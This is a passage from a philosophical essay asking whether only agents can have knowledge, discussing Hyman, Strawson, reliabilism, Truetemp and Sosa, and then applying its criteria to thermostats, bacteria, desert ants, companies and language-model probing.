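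One could rescue the conclusion by using "agent" more broadly, as Hyman does. According to Buckareff's (2016) *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, a review of Hyman's 2015 book, Hyman extends agency beyond animals that can form intentions to agents with "functionally differentiated parts". A thermostat has such parts too, so we would say little about knowers by calling them agents in this sense.

Ryle also argued that knowing how to do things comes before knowing facts, and *Hyman, Ryle, and the Unity of Knowledge* (2025) contends that Hyman has no plausible answer to this. If Ryle is right, something that didn't know how to do anything couldn't know any facts. But this doesn't show that a knower must be able to move, because people also know how to do things that require no movement, such as long division in their heads.

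### Awake on the operating table

Patients occasionally wake up during surgery while a drug keeps their muscles still. Suppose one of them, Ruth, hears the surgeon say the operation has gone well. She can't speak, open her eyes or squeeze anyone's hand, but surely she knows it has gone well. When the drug wears off and she repeats what the surgeon said, nobody will think she has only just learned it.

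One could say that Ruth is still a mental agent. She can stop worrying, plan what to tell her family and work out when she will be home, all because the operation has gone well. On Hyman's account, that is more than enough. Even on Strawson's view of thinking, she can turn her mind from one subject to another.

Another reply is that Ruth still has the ability and has lost only the means of exercising it. A pianist on a train with no piano still has the ability to play. Similarly, Ruth could tell us about the operation if her muscles worked. Whether the paralysis turns out to be permanent makes no difference, just as the coming storm did not change what the crew of Flint's ship could do with its map beforehand.

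This reply explains why Ruth differs from a rock. If we connected her brain to a device that turned her attempts to speak into sound, she could tell us how the operation went. A loudspeaker connected to a rock with the same news carved on it would make no sound until we added a machine to read the carving.

The difference between Ruth and a thermometer may be that she already has purposes that her muscles would serve. A thermometer would control the heating if we gave it a switch, but we would have to supply the purpose too. That may be why it would be odd to say that it knows the room is cold and merely can't do anything about it. If this is right, the agency that matters here is having ends of one's own, which Ruth still has despite her paralysis.

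### The Weather Watchers

Ruth used to be able to act, but Strawson also imagined creatures, the Weather Watchers, that never could. They are rooted to the ground and take a great interest in the weather. They have experiences, beliefs and desires, and may long for the sun to come out, but they have no disposition to behave in any way.

The story was aimed at the theory that wanting something is a disposition to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the objection succeeds, noting that people also want things they believe they can't influence, such as a win for their team. Roughley then removes the creatures' capacity for pleasure and displeasure as well. These "Disaffected Weather Watchers" could still set standards for the weather and note whether it met them. But they could not want anything without the capacity to believe, because wanting the sun to come out requires some conception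 of things being one way or another.

Roughley adds that believing arguably doesn't depend on wanting, so we can try to imagine a Weather Watcher that wants nothing. It sees that the clouds are dark, and that is its reason for believing that it will rain. On Hyman's account, it therefore knows that the clouds are dark. But it pursues no end, so it isn't an agent on the minimal definition of agency. If this creature is possible, then not every knower is an agent.

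We can't reply that the creature has lost only the means to act, because it has no purposes that limbs would help it achieve. Even if belief aims at truth, the creature may not have the purpose of being right about the weather. Philosophers who say that belief aims at truth may mean only that a false belief is a mistake, and a creature can make mistakes without trying to avoid them.

A more radical reply is that the creature Strawson describes is impossible. David Armstrong, for example, explained wanting mainly by how it causes action. McGinn, in *Mind and Behavior*, expresses the thought behind such theories, that the way a mental state operates seems essential to it. A pain could not work exactly as a belief does. If believing that it will rain consists partly in being disposed to take shelter, a creature with no disposition to behave can't have that belief.

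However, a belief can affect other mental states without affecting behaviour. Owens (2014) treats mental states of this kind as dispositions to act, think and feel. A Weather Watcher that believed it would rain would expect puddles, and might be disappointed. One that merely hoped for rain would not expect puddles, and would be relieved when the first drops fell. Belief and hope would therefore play different roles, though neither would involve behaviour. This seems enough to make the Weather Watchers conceivable, although it is hard to see how they would have evolved or how we could tell that they had minds.

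A creature that never does anything would lack what Elizabeth Anscombe called "practical knowledge", a person's knowledge of what they are intentionally doing, but it could still know that it is raining. If you think you are drinking your own coffee and someone tells you that it is theirs, you put the cup down as well as changing your mind about whose coffee it is, because the mistake was in what you did. Campbell argues that practical knowledge rests on an intention, while knowledge of the weather rests on a belief.

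### A state of mind

Knowledge may be a mental state in its own right rather than an ability, as Timothy Williamson holds. He regards this view as common sense. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) recalls a 1994 talk on the subject, after which a professor of English literature seemed to wonder why anyone would write a paper on so easy a question. On this view, a rock knows nothing because it has no mind, not because it cannot act. Ruth and the Weather Watchers have minds, so they can know things.

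Part of Williamson's case appeals to action. In an example that Bricker reports, a burglar who knows that there is a diamond in a house will search for longer than one who merely believes it. But this shows only that knowledge helps to explain what burglars do, and something can help to explain action without depending on it. For example, a red light helps to explain why drivers stop, but it is red whether or not any drivers are there.

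Bricker also describes a drawback of the view. Early on 15 April 1865, people all over the world knew that Abraham Lincoln was president. When he died at 7:22 that morning, they stopped knowing it, although most of them would not hear the news for some time. If knowledge is a mental state, the mental states of millions of people changed at that moment without anything changing in their heads.

The ability account handles this case more easily. After 7:22, Lincoln's being president could no longer be anyone's reason for anything, because he wasn't president. Losing an ability this way is not strange. An unchanged key can no longer open a door once somebody has changed the lock. In *Knowledge and evidence*, Hyman (2006) argued that his theory resembles Williamson's but explains considerably more.

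An older alternative makes awareness fundamental. John Cook Wilson, who taught at Oxford before the First World War, held that knowing at its most basic is "apprehending", roughly being consciously aware of a fact. We still know things while asleep, which Cook Wilson explained as a capacity to become aware of them again. Antognazza (2020), in *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief*, finds a similar picture in Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas. In this tradition, knowing is like seeing in that the thing known is present to the mind, which does not require the knower to act.

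Cook Wilson could agree that people who know things can usually act on them. Longworth shows how by citing Aristotle's comparison with sight. Sight only shows us what is there and doesn't make anything, though we would hardly move without it. Ruth could still see if someone lifted her eyelids. Likewise, knowledge might show us the facts, while a separate ability lets us do things because of them.

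This challenges the claim that knowing a fact is the ability to be guided by it. According to Longworth, both sides can accept that anyone with this ability knows the fact. They disagree about whether knowing is the ability itself or something that normally comes with it. The argument that only agents know relies on Ryle's view that knowing is the ability itself, but Longworth finds nothing in Ryle that settles the disagreement.

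To separate the two views, we would need a creature that was aware that it was raining but could draw no conclusion from this, feel nothing about it and do nothing because of it. Cook Wilson could say that the creature knows it is raining, while Hyman would have to deny this. But if the creature can't even conclude that the weather isn't dry, it is doubtful that it is aware *that* it is raining, though it may see the rain.

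### Could consciousness make the difference?

Unlike a rock, a Weather Watcher has experiences. For Cook Wilson, this could be what makes the Weather Watcher a knower, since being consciously aware of a fact is already knowing it. Ryle was suspicious of such acts of awareness. He thought philosophers had wrongly assumed that there must be acts of knowing and, because nobody could observe them, had placed them in a "secret grotto" inside the person.

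Experience alone is not enough for knowledge. A creature that felt only a dull ache would know nothing about the weather. A knower also doesn't have to be having experiences at the time, since people still know their own names during dreamless sleep.

In *Mental Reality*, Strawson thinks a lack of experience would disqualify even something that can act from knowing anything. He says we have a powerful intuition that only an experiencing being can believe, fear or understand anything, though he doesn't present this as an argument. He imagines two machines that ask and answer personal questions, one "kind" and the other "heartless". If neither has any experience, we don't think the first is really kind, because there is nobody there to be kind.

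Strawson's view is easy to accept for a box that sorts circles from squares by letting them drop through a round hole and a square one. It is harder to accept for another of his cases, a living creature that has no experiences but sorts the shapes by their reflected light, using processes as similar as possible to those in our brains. He has to say that these processes are not mental in the creature, even if the same processes are mental in us. He concedes that this may not seem satisfactory.

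Strawson cites Justin Leiber for the opposite view. Leiber credits Alan Turing with the idea that "thinking is thinking", whether it happens in neurons or microchips. On this view, something that reasons about shapes could know about them without experiencing them.

Hyman's definition doesn't mention experience, so the ability account might seem to favour Leiber. But Longworth argues that a person plausibly has to be consciously aware of a fact to act in the light of it. If you know that a shop closes early on Wednesdays but can't bring this to mind, it won't be your reason for hurrying. The example gives good reason to think that knowledge has to be accessible before it can guide anyone, but weaker reason to think that access requires experience, because a computer that fails to retrieve a file can't use its contents either.

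Suppose that a creature with no experiences keeps to the edge of the pond whenever the ice is thin, and works out that the ice won't bear a sledge. Leiber could say that the thinness of the ice is its reason for both. Hyman's definition would then imply that the creature knows the ice is thin. Strawson would say that it believes nothing about the ice, even if it never falls in.

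## Whether a knower must be responsible for its beliefs

We often hold people responsible for what they believe. We criticise someone for believing a rumour without checking it and admire someone who checks it first, but we don't criticise or admire a rock for its scratches. Perhaps responsibility separates knowers from everything else. If knowledge requires responsibility for one's beliefs, and only agents are responsible for anything, then only agents have knowledge.

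The main opposition comes from reliabilism, the view that knowledge is roughly true belief from a source that is usually right. People can meet this condition without doing anything to deserve credit. If reliability is what matters, many instruments do better than people.

### The thermometer that speaks

In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, Armstrong (1973) tried to stop a regress that Plato had noticed. If I need reasons in order to know something, and I must know those reasons too, then I need reasons for my reasons, and so on without end. Armstrong proposed that some beliefs are knowledge simply because of their connection to the world, even if the believer can't give reasons for them.

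His model was a good thermometer. Laws of nature connect its reading with the temperature, so if it reads 20 degrees, the temperature must be 20 degrees. Mattey (2002), in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, quotes the matching condition for people. Someone who believes p without inferring it knows p if a law-like connection between the belief and the fact means that, given the belief, p must be true.

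A belief can be knowledge even if the fact it is about didn't cause it. Something in my body today might make me ill tomorrow and also make me believe that I will be ill. Armstrong thought that this belief could be knowledge, although tomorrow's illness can't cause it. It also isn't enough for the fact to cause the belief. Armstrong imagined someone so deranged that almost any strong stimulus makes them believe they are hearing a certain sound. One day the stimulus is that sound. The sound causes a true belief, but a bright light might have had the same effect, so the belief isn't knowledge.

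Armstrong could answer, as Dretske did, that the thermometer itself doesn't know the temperature because it has no beliefs. But in a puzzle that appears to come from Hetherington's *Knowledge Puzzles* (1996), a thermometer tells you the temperature aloud when you look at it and raise your eyebrows. If this thermometer doesn't know the temperature because it has no beliefs, would a person who had beliefs but was otherwise just like it know the temperature? And do you have less evidence that the thermometer knows the temperature than you have that a friend knows it?

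The voice makes the thermometer seem like one of Craig's informants, but the thermometer was just as accurate before it could talk. You also have more evidence about the friend, who can tell you whether the pond will freeze and what to think if another thermometer gives a different reading, while the thermometer can only repeat the number. A reliabilist could add that nobody believes it is 20 degrees without understanding something of this sort, so having a belief is a bigger difference between the friend and the thermometer than the puzzle suggests.

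Azzouni (2020), by contrast, suggests that we can attribute knowledge equally to children, animals and devices. On this view, the strict conditions that philosophers place on knowers apply only in special cases. This removes the puzzle, but the friend still understands the temperature in a way that the thermometer doesn't, and we would need another word for that.

### Mr Truetemp

Keith Lehrer tried to show that a person could register the temperature as reliably as a good thermometer and still not know it. In his story, which Nagel (2012) quotes in *Knowledge and Reliability*, a surgeon implants a device in the head of a Mr Truetemp, who doesn't know it is there. The device senses the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts each thought and never checks a thermometer. He now thinks that it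 is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer was sure that Truetemp doesn't know this, because he has no idea where the thought came from or that such thoughts are almost always correct.

Laurence BonJour had already described a similar case. A clairvoyant has reliable beliefs about certain subjects but has never had any evidence that they are reliable. BonJour called her irresponsible for accepting them, since as far as she can tell they are no better than hunches.

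Lehrer's explanation was that a knower must possess correct information and also be in a position to judge it correct. This threatens to bring back the regress, because Truetemp would have to assess his thoughts about the temperature and then, presumably, whatever he used to assess them. Lehrer thought we can manage with one or two sweeping assumptions, such as that we are trustworthy in what we accept. Most adults probably assume this, but it is hard to believe that a baby must assume it before it can know that its mother is in the room.

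Mattey suggests that Lehrer and his opponents are describing different kinds of knowledge, and that they keep arguing only because each side wants to call its own kind simply "knowledge". Reliabilists have mostly argued about the case itself instead.

Alvin Goldman, the best-known reliabilist, agreed that Truetemp seems not to know, but thought this intuition misleading. On his account, we judge a way of forming beliefs by comparing it with familiar good examples, such as seeing and remembering, and an implanted thermometer resembles none of them. Nagel objects that this explains why we might have no opinion about Truetemp, but not why we think badly of him.

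Nagel replies that Truetemp isn't reliable. The device makes him think of a temperature, which isn't yet a belief. He forms the belief only when he accepts this puzzling thought without looking into it. That is a bad way to form beliefs, even if a surgeon has arranged for the thoughts to be true. One could insist that the device also produces the acceptance, as Lehrer's story says, so the whole process is reliable. Nagel answers that we are then poor judges of the case, because we find it hard to imagine forming beliefs with so little self-consciousness.

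*Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that the Truetemp story leaves too much out. Adapting to a new sense is normally slow and difficult, so the surgeon must have done far more than implant a device under the scalp. Readers who realise this reportedly stop thinking that Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified.

A lizard might hatch with a sense of temperature as accurate as Truetemp's and move into the shade when it gets too hot. We wouldn't fault it for never checking a thermometer. If Truetemp is at fault, it is because he noticed something odd and could have investigated. His case gives us some reason to think that people can lose knowledge through carelessness, but not that a creature incapable of care lacks knowledge.

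### Rust and a parrot

Brandom's objection to reliabilism in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* also applies to the lizard. A chunk of iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so we could say it sorts its surroundings into two kinds. Thermostats and land mines also respond reliably to what is around them. Someone could train a parrot to say "That's red" exactly when a person would. Brandom thinks that none of these has observational knowledge.

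On this account, which comes from Wilfrid Sellars, observing that something is red takes both the ability to respond reliably to red things, which the parrot has, and the ability to give and ask for reasons. Someone who calls a tie red is committed to its being coloured, can't also call it green, and could defend the claim by pointing out that the tie is scarlet. The parrot doesn't treat anything as following from its words or ruling them out, so they mean nothing to it, though we may learn something from them, as we do from an instrument reading.

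The speaking thermometer is in the same position as the parrot. We could wire it to add "so it is above freezing" to every reading above zero, but Brandom also requires a speaker to endorse what it says, by taking on a commitment that others can challenge. Sellars illustrated endorsement with John, who works in a tie shop. When the shop gets electric lights, John finds that ties he would call green under them are blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green", which expresses the same response but withholds the endorsement. Truetemp could likewise have said that it only seemed to be 104 degrees.

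Some digital thermometers display a warning when the battery is low, which is a little like withholding an endorsement. But a designer had to foresee that problem, whereas John could learn to distrust his eyes in a new situation, for instance if a customer told him that the shop window was tinted.

For Sellars, though, grasping a concept means mastering the use of a word. This implies that dogs and babies have no observational knowledge, which is hard to accept. A dog that hears a familiar engine and runs to the door seems to know who is coming, and even to have inferred it. One could agree with Brandom that a knower must grasp what follows from what, but deny that this requires language.

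Brandom also questions whether reliability is definite enough to settle who knows. Suppose Barney is looking at a real barn in a village where all the barns are real. The surrounding county is full of fake barns that he couldn't tell from real ones, but fakes are rare in the country as a whole. His barn-spotting is reliable in the village and the country but not in the county, so it is unclear whether he counts as reliable. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this doesn't undermine an account on which a belief is knowledge if it tracks the truth. On that account, tracking depends on how likely the person would be to hold the belief if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

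### Credit for getting it right

Truetemp and the parrot both suggest that a knower must have some part in getting things right. One can turn this thought into an argument that only agents know:

1. To know something is to get it right in a way that is to one's own credit.
2. Only an agent can deserve credit.
3. So only agents know anything.

The idea of credit has some appeal apart from this argument, because it explains why a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Ernest Sosa developed it by comparing believing with archery, and Carter and McKenna's *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge* sets out and defends his account. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Similarly, Sosa calls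 a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and he calls apt belief "animal knowledge".

"Reflective knowledge" requires more. A good archer can also tell which shots are worth taking. Similarly, for Sosa, a person has the best sort of knowledge, or knows something "full well", when a competent assessment of their own reliability guides what they believe. In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), he treats a judgement in the full sense as an attempt to affirm something not just correctly but aptly. His example is an eye test in which the letters become too small for you to be sure of them, but you keep guessing because the technician asks you to. Even if your guesses at that line are always right, you aren't judging what the letters are, because you don't take yourself to be reliable.

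Sosa also considers Simone, a trainee pilot who on any given morning might be in a real plane or in a simulator she couldn't tell from one. Today she is flying, and believes that she is. Sosa says she has animal knowledge of this, just as a basketball player in an indoor arena can shoot skilfully even if the game might easily have been outdoors in a gale. But he says she lacks reflective knowledge. Hilary Kornblith objected that Sosa can't ignore what might easily have happened when he assesses her eyesight, and then count it against her when he assesses her judgement. Carter and McKenna answer that the two abilities differ because judging whether conditions are right requires an ability to notice when they are wrong, while seeing requires only that they are right.

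Other philosophers require more for credit. According to Oliveira, in *Externalism About Knowledge*, Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge is contact with reality through responsible intellectual agency, which depends partly on the knower's motives. This account suits a scientist who has been careful with the evidence, but it is less suited to someone who glances up and sees that the light is on.

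Fairweather and Montemayor, in *Knowledge, Dexterity, and Attention* (2017), try to show that knowledge requires agency but not reflection. Their introduction, *Why Only Agents Are Knowers*, proposes asking which form of agency knowledge requires, rather than whether it requires any. Their answer is attention. For example, someone riding a bicycle at speed must track how things around them are moving and ignore nearly everything else. Practised riders do this automatically, and would probably do it worse if they thought about it. Fairweather and Montemayor regard this ease as a sign that the rider is skilled, not passive.

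They think that perceiving and remembering work in much the same way. What you are trying to do determines which facts are relevant, and you coordinate many smaller processes to keep hold of those facts. No single process in your visual system is an agent, but you coordinate the processes, so you deserve the credit when you get something right. They reject Sosa's demand for a second-order affirmation because you usually attend to the world and not to your own beliefs.

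### Does seeing deserve credit?

Suppose you are absorbed in a book when a door slams. You know there was a bang, although you weren't listening for one and couldn't have avoided hearing it. Fairweather and Montemayor describe selective attention as actively attending to something for a reason or purpose, but that doesn't describe how you heard the bang. They could reply that your hearing is organised to interrupt you when something might matter to you. That is plausible, but on that account your agency consists in having well-organised senses, and it is no longer clear that you did anything.

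Knowledge from other people raises a different problem for the claim that knowledge requires credit. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, a visitor arrives in Chicago, asks the first passer-by for directions to a famous tower, and gets excellent ones. The visitor now knows the way, but most of the credit seems to belong to the passer-by. John Greco replies that a football player who receives a brilliant pass in front of an open goal and taps the ball in still deserves credit for scoring, though the pass was harder, unlike a player who wasn't looking and scored because the ball bounced off their head. The visitor asked a sensible person, understood the answer and would have doubted an absurd one. This seems enough for some credit, but if a little credit is enough for knowledge, the claim that knowledge requires credit rules out much less than it seemed to.

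The argument's premises are that knowing something requires deserving credit for being right, and that only agents can deserve credit. The main difficulty is finding a single meaning of "credit" that makes both true. A stopped thermometer that reads 20 degrees is sometimes right by luck, whereas a working thermometer is right because of how it works. If that is enough for credit, the working thermometer deserves it, and the second premise is false. If credit means praise, perhaps only agents deserve it, but then the first premise is false, because people can know that it is raining without earning praise for noticing.

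The best candidate is Fairweather and Montemayor's condition that success be due to abilities the knower integrates in pursuit of its own ends. This condition doesn't require praise, and it excludes the thermometer, whose parts work together only for our ends. But the thermometer also lacks beliefs, so we can't tell from this case whether knowing requires ends or beliefs. The Weather Watcher that wants nothing is a better test because it has beliefs but no ends. If it is right about the clouds because of its excellent eyesight, it is hard to see why we should deny that it knows.

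### Animals that never reflect

Kornblith thinks we should find out what knowledge is by studying it, as we would gold or water. According to Stephens, in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, Kornblith assigns this task to cognitive ethology, the science of animal minds, and concludes that reliabilists are right about what knowledge is. Stephens questions whether one science should have this special role. Ethologists may well be interested in reliable belief, and lawyers or teachers in something else. Still, if scientists have to credit animals with knowledge to explain how they find food, a philosopher needs a good reason to say the scientists are wrong.

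Kornblith also doubts that reflection does us much good. People are bad at identifying what causes their beliefs. Carter and McKenna report, for example, that the colours of a politician's campaign materials affected how trustworthy people found the politician. Few people would suspect this however long they reflected. They would more likely think of respectable reasons for the opinion they already held, which is why Kornblith calls much reflection "an exercise in self-congratulation".

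Carter and McKenna also cite opposing evidence collected by Declan Smithies. In one experiment, people solved problems better when they put their reasoning into words. In another, deliberation stopped people from giving more to an identifiable victim than to anonymous ones, but it didn't increase what they gave to the anonymous ones. Reflecting on traumatic experiences also seems to improve well-being. Only the first result clearly concerns accuracy, so Carter and McKenna are right not to rest their case on reliability.

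They rely more on the idea that reflective knowledge is valuable in another way. Sosa compares unreflective knowledge to getting some benefit by luck in the dark. Kornblith responds, in effect, by asking what a perfectly reliable being that never reflects would lack. Carter and McKenna answer that it would miss many truths about its own beliefs and might lack understanding. They may be right, but knowing less about itself wouldn't make the being know less about other things, such as the weather.

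*Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, by Perrine, also defends Sosa, suggesting that animal and reflective knowledge differ in kind because they involve different skills. But asking other people is a skill too, and Kornblith sees no need for a special kind of "consultative" knowledge.

Kornblith holds that there is no special epistemic agency, only agency in general. We can decide to look again or to ask a friend, just as we can decide to go for a walk. Reflection doesn't obviously add anything more. If seeing is too automatic to be something I do, the thoughts that come to me when I reflect on what I saw may be automatic too. I could reflect on those thoughts, but the same question would arise about the new ones.

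### Answering to reasons

Perhaps knowledge requires a more modest kind of responsibility, where a knower needn't reflect while all is going well but must be ready to respond if something counts against the belief. Philosophers call such considerations defeaters. John responds to one when he stops trusting the shop's lights, and Truetemp ignores one when he dismisses his own puzzlement.

This readiness may be required only of those capable of it. *The Impossibility of Mere Animal Knowledge for Reflective Subjects* (2020) argues from the literature on defeat that someone who can reflect cannot have mere animal knowledge. If so, the fact that the lizard doesn't check its beliefs doesn't excuse Truetemp from checking his.

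Williams (2015), in *What's So Special about Human Knowledge?*, likewise confines responsibility to mature human knowledge. On his account, an adult who knows something has authority on the subject, which brings accountability, a duty to take care and liability to sanction. The liability is strict, in that people can lose their authority through no fault of their own. If your watch has stopped and you haven't noticed, people needn't blame you for giving the wrong time, but they will stop asking you. Williams makes a good case that adults have a special standing as knowers. It doesn't follow that they have a special kind of knowledge, since an adult and an infant might know the same thing in the same way while only the adult has to answer for it.

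An instrument can also be part of a knower without being a knower itself. Some philosophers hold that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it in the right way. Suppose Truetemp finds out about his device, has it tested, and learns to ignore it when he has a fever. The device would then seem to contribute to his knowledge of the temperature much as his eyes do to his knowledge of colours.

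In *Agency, relativism and extended knowledge*, Cañas (2025) asks whether a theory that combines this view of the mind with a reliabilist version of virtue epistemology can explain how agents are responsible. He takes responsibility to involve having and using a disposition to respond appropriately to defeating reasons. He argues that the theory's basic principles lead to scepticism, and that it can succeed only if we add epistemic relativism, roughly the view that whether a belief is well supported depends on a set of standards, and that no set is uniquely correct. Whether Truetemp's response to his fever was appropriate, and so whether he knows the temperature, would then depend on whose standards we apply. This is a serious drawback for Flint, who wanted a fact about the physical system that held whatever anyone's standards were.

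### From the thermostat to the infant

The table shows how much agency each view requires and how it seems to classify three of the test cases. Some of these philosophers don't discuss all three, so some entries are inferred from their views.

| View | What a knower needs | Thermostat | Insect | Infant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azzouni | No agency, and devices can qualify | Can know | Can know | Can know |
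| Armstrong | A belief with a law-like connection to the fact | No | If it has beliefs | Yes |
| Kornblith | A reliably produced true belief | No | If it has beliefs | Yes |
| Sosa, on animal knowledge | A belief that is true because of competence | No | If it has beliefs | Yes |
| Fairweather and Montemayor | Integrated attention that serves the knower's ends | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| Sosa, on reflective knowledge | A competent assessment of one's own reliability | No | No | No |
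| Brandom | Commitments that one can give reasons for | No | No | Not yet |

An insect that follows one scent and ignores a dozen others may well be attending to something for its own ends. But Fairweather and Montemayor also say that the agency needed for knowledge consists of the skills for making reliable assertions, and no insect asserts anything in the ordinary sense. Taken strictly, this requirement would also exclude young infants. Fairweather and Montemayor could avoid that result by appealing to their claim that these skills are continuous with simpler forms of agency, but they would then have to say which forms are too simple for knowledge.

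Infants are the hardest case for the more demanding views. A one-year-old who sees a ball roll under the sofa and crawls after it seems to know where the ball is, but can't defend the belief or assess its own eyesight. Brandom could say that we treat children as knowers before they are, partly because this is how they learn to give reasons. That is probably true of some things we say to babies. But it would be strange if the child couldn't know where a ball had gone until a few years later, when it can explain that the ball is under the sofa because it rolled there.

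## Thermostats, plants, companies and language models judged by the criteria

A one-year-old who crawls after a ball meets every criterion considered so far except responsibility for its beliefs. Other cases are more mixed. The table applies all five criteria to seven systems. Information that one reader can use may be useless to another, so the third column lists who can use it.

| System | Correlated with the facts? | Who can use the information? | Represents the facts, and could be wrong? | Ready for action? | Responsible for its beliefs? |
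|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in orbit | Yes | Almost nobody | No | No | No |
| Timetable | Usually | Passengers | Yes, to passengers | Only for passengers | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | The thermostat and its owner | Disputed | Yes, for one action | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | The bacterium | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Desert ant | Yes | The ant | Probably | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Its staff, if they pool it | Yes, through staff and records | Usually | Yes, in law |
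| Language model | Yes | The model, and researchers in part | Yes, in the best-tested cases | Yes | Disputed |

Unlike the rock and the timetable, the thermostat is hard to classify. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes", meaning states that work somewhat like beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. The term lets us describe machines without first deciding whether they have minds. But if knowing requires a mind, we can't use it to determine whether a thermostat knows that the room is cold.

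### A bacterium looking for food

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles for a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells and found that they swam for longer before tumbling when heading towards food, which makes them drift towards it without steering.

In the same year, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly mixed bacteria of a related kind into a solution that was richer in food but had the same concentration everywhere. The cells swam smoothly for a while, as if they were approaching food. Since no direction was better than any other, they must have detected the improvement by comparing the present with the recent past. Later work traced this short memory to small chemical tags that enzymes add to and remove from the cell's receptors. The number of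 tags lags behind the concentration outside, so it serves as a record of the concentration a few seconds ago.

The bacterium has information about its surroundings and acts on it. One could also call Macnab and Koshland's cells wrong, because they behaved as if they were heading somewhere better. Julius Adler had reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't digest, and that mutants that can't digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it.

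It is unclear what Adler's mutants got wrong. They were mistaken if their receptors represent food, but right if the receptors represent galactose. Dretske could show that a child's concept was of water and not of oxygen by presenting some rust, which contains oxygen, but the bacterium never learns to treat digestible and indigestible chemicals differently. One could appeal to evolution, since the receptors presumably exist because they led earlier cells to food. That gives the bacterium a better claim to represent something than the wet rock has. Still, if we can't say what the bacterium takes to be the case without appealing to its evolutionary history, it seems premature to credit it with knowledge.

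### The ant's way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander far from their nests in search of food and then run almost straight home, even across salt flats with hardly any landmarks. They do this by path integration, keeping a running total of how far they have gone in each direction, which they judge mainly from the sky. If an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west.

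Researchers have tested this by picking up ants at a feeding place and releasing them somewhere else. A displaced ant runs in about the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the feeding place, then searches in loops around a spot where there is no nest. An ant caught just after it gets home and released at the same place has no distance left to run, so it begins searching at once. The two ants are in the same surroundings, so their different behavior must come from their records of the journey.

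Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf altered one part of that record in 2006. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to food. Before the journey home, they lengthened some ants' legs with pig-bristle stilts and shortened others' to stumps. The ants on stilts ran about 15 metres before looking for the nest, and those on stumps ran less than 6. Ants that later walked both ways on their altered legs got the distance about right. The ants apparently measure distance by something like counting steps.

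This is good evidence of representation, because we can explain where each ant searched by saying it had a record of the distance that was wrong for its new legs. This is also a better test than Flint's displacement test, which the pebble in its hollow passed as easily as an ant would. The pebble has no separate record of its hollow that we could make false while leaving everything else unchanged.

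An ant that nobody has interfered with has an accurate record of where its nest is. The record is accurate because of a reliable ability, and the ant uses it for its own ends, so it is hard to deny that the ant knows which way home is. The best reason for doubt is that the record may be too specialised to be a belief, since the ant seems to use it for little besides finding its way to places and back. But that would be a reason to say that the ant knows very little, rather than nothing.

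### What a company knows

A company has plenty of information, but it may be scattered among people who never talk to one another. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a law that required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than the limit. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it, and the appeal court approved this instruction.

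Epistemic logicians call this distributed knowledge. It extends Fagin and colleagues' definition of knowledge from a single component to a group, which knows whatever is true in every global state compatible with all of its members' local states. If Ann knows that a payment came from a certain account and Bob knows that the account belongs to a thief, they have distributed knowledge that the payment came from a thief, even if they have never met.

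But a company can't act on what Ann and Bob would work out together unless they do get together, so it may have very little usable information. The American rule makes more sense as a way to stop companies from profiting by keeping their staff ignorant. English criminal courts have generally refused to add up employees' knowledge in this way, and have looked for a senior person who knew enough. The two countries' judges disagree about when a company should have to answer for the information its employees had, but they needn't disagree about who had which information.

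### Information inside a language model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. Researchers can read all of these numbers. David Bau, who studies the inside of neural networks, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that computer scientists can look at billions of these signals within minutes, whereas neuroscientists can take five years to look at a handful of neurons. Working out what the numbers mean is harder than reading them.

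A probe is a small program designed to read some fact from a network's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind with an imaginary network of three neurons. If their activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the network processes text about cats, those numbers define a direction, and we can check how closely a new set of activations points in that direction. More often, researchers train the probe on labelled examples, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, and test it on new ones.

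*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) explains how a probe's score relates to mutual information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, there is 1 bit to learn. If a probe then averages 0.2 bits on new sentences under Xu and colleagues' scoring rule, the activations have at least 0.8 bits of mutual information with the answer. They may have more, because a better probe might exist.

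*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if mental representation consists in carrying information, there is no special obstacle to language models representing the world. That may be so, but finding information in a model doesn't show that the model knows anything. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the activations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They can't contain more, because the model calculates them from the sentence. If different sentences always produce different activations, they don't contain less either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. So if being able to extract information from something were enough for it to have knowledge, a slip of paper with a sentence written on it would know the sentence's grammar.

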